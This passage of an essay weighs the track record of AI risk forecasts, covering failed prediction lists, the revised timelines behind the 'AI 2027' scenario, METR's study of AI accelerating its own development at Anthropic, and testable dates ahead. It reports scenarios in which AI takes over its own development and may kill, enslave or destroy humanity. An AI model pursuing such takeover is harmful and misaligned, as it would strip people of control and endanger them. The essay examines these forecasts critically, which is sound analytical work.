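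Many of the supposed false alarms were proposals for precautions. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, recommended strict controls on models trained with at least 10^23 calculations, although companies had already released some models of that size without disaster. Someone can propose a precaution without predicting that a catastrophe will happen if it is not taken. By the cost-loss rule, even a tiny probability can justify a precaution if the loss would be human extinction. But if an organisation keeps asking for controls on models that prove harmless, a listener can reasonably suspect that it sees danger too readily.

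The writer also said it would be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if no AI capable of taking power from humanity appeared within ten years. Other sources are harder to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates for AI, so he can't be faulted or credited for his timing.

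### Collections of failed predictions

Two websites track how predictions about AI turned out. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failed predictions included a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when two AI pioneers predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years.

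Neither site helps much in judging warnings. Only five of the Ledger's forecasts have been settled, and none of those was about a catastrophe. The Archive lists only failures and predictions that are still open, so it would look much the same whether forecasters were usually wrong or usually right. Some of the failures it lists came true later than predicted, such as a computer beating the world chess champion, which happened in 1997.

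Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September.

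Such results support only the first half of a typical warning about AI, which says that very capable AI will arrive soon and that it will then do terrible harm. Anyone who doubted the first claim because earlier enthusiasts had been wrong should now doubt it less. The second claim needs its own evidence. Marcus (2026) disputes it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day. His objection, which does not depend on the past record of whoever gives the warning, is that he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would kill every human being.

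Others suspect that companies warn about AI to make their products sound powerful. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. This is good evidence against the suspicion, but it isn't good evidence that the 10% is accurate. The median researcher in the same survey expected AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in about 2054, and according to Todd it solved one in September 2026. People who misjudged AI's abilities by 28 years may also have misjudged its dangers, but that mistake doesn't show whether their estimate of the danger is too high or too low.

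Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%, but also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The same article gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. If the next decade passes safely, that will be very strong evidence against Yampolskiy's figure, assuming he meant it for that period, but only weak evidence against Hinton's. A critic who treats "the doomers" as one source will miss this difference.

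### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and may go on to destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write it, have forecast when AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything. The table gives their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought such AI had an even chance of arriving. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

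| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the dates had moved later. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The group complained that several newspapers had compared 2027, the year he once thought most likely, with the date its new model gave when every input was set to its median value. It said that one had compared 2027 with his own new median. A forecaster may consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think a later date more probable than not, so the most likely year can be earlier than the median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the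 scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. His median therefore moved from 2028 to 2030. The complaint is fair, though the group should have expected people to read the year in the scenario's title as a prediction.

The AI 2027 scenario was too fast, but not by much. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, which calls for some caution, but they had published their numbers beforehand. The scenario was too slow on at least one measure. Todd notes that it gave the largest AI company yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was running at about $65 billion.

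The dates moved earlier again during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

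Their main reason was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself might account for about 80% of the extra speed. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

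Either the forecasters had been too cautious or METR's estimate is too high. METR found a pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. At 1.1 times, AI's contribution would be very small. METR called the 80% a guess, and it left the evidence for one important step, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, out of the public version of its report. The group may therefore have reacted too strongly to one uncertain study.

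The forecasters moved their dates in both directions and explained why, so the changes alone are not a reason to distrust them. But some of the changes were large. Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2035 within seven months in 2025, and about a year later he expected AI to replace the best researchers in 2027. A listener should therefore treat any single date from the group as uncertain by several years, even when its members sound sure.

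If METR's findings are right, AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected in the 2008 debate. But this is happening inside large companies with vast computing power, and by a factor of about 1.7, so his picture of a few programmers producing a sudden leap still looks wrong.

### The next dates to check

Some warnings about AI now have both a probability and a deadline. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would have killed or enslaved people like the reader, or otherwise ended normal life. If none of this has happened by November 2027, critics will probably mock the warning. But Shlegeris gave that outcome a chance of about 80%, so it would favour a sceptic who had been certain of it by only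 1.25 to 1.

The forecast about AI researchers is a much better test. Suppose the forecasters' "likely" in 2027 meant a 70% chance, while a doubter gave 10%. If such AI arrives in time, the result will favour the forecasters by 7 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the doubter by 3 to 1. The forecasters said in advance that they assumed no deliberate slowdown, so if companies or governments slow development, a listener should not count the result as a failed forecast.

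Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a similar test for the whole movement. He argued that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He expected to hear then that the danger was still just around the corner. The test is useful because he proposed it in advance, but people can disagree about how a situation feels. They could instead check whether AI companies still need human researchers. If the companies do, listeners should trust the movement's dates less, but they will have learned very little about what happens once the companies no longer need those researchers.
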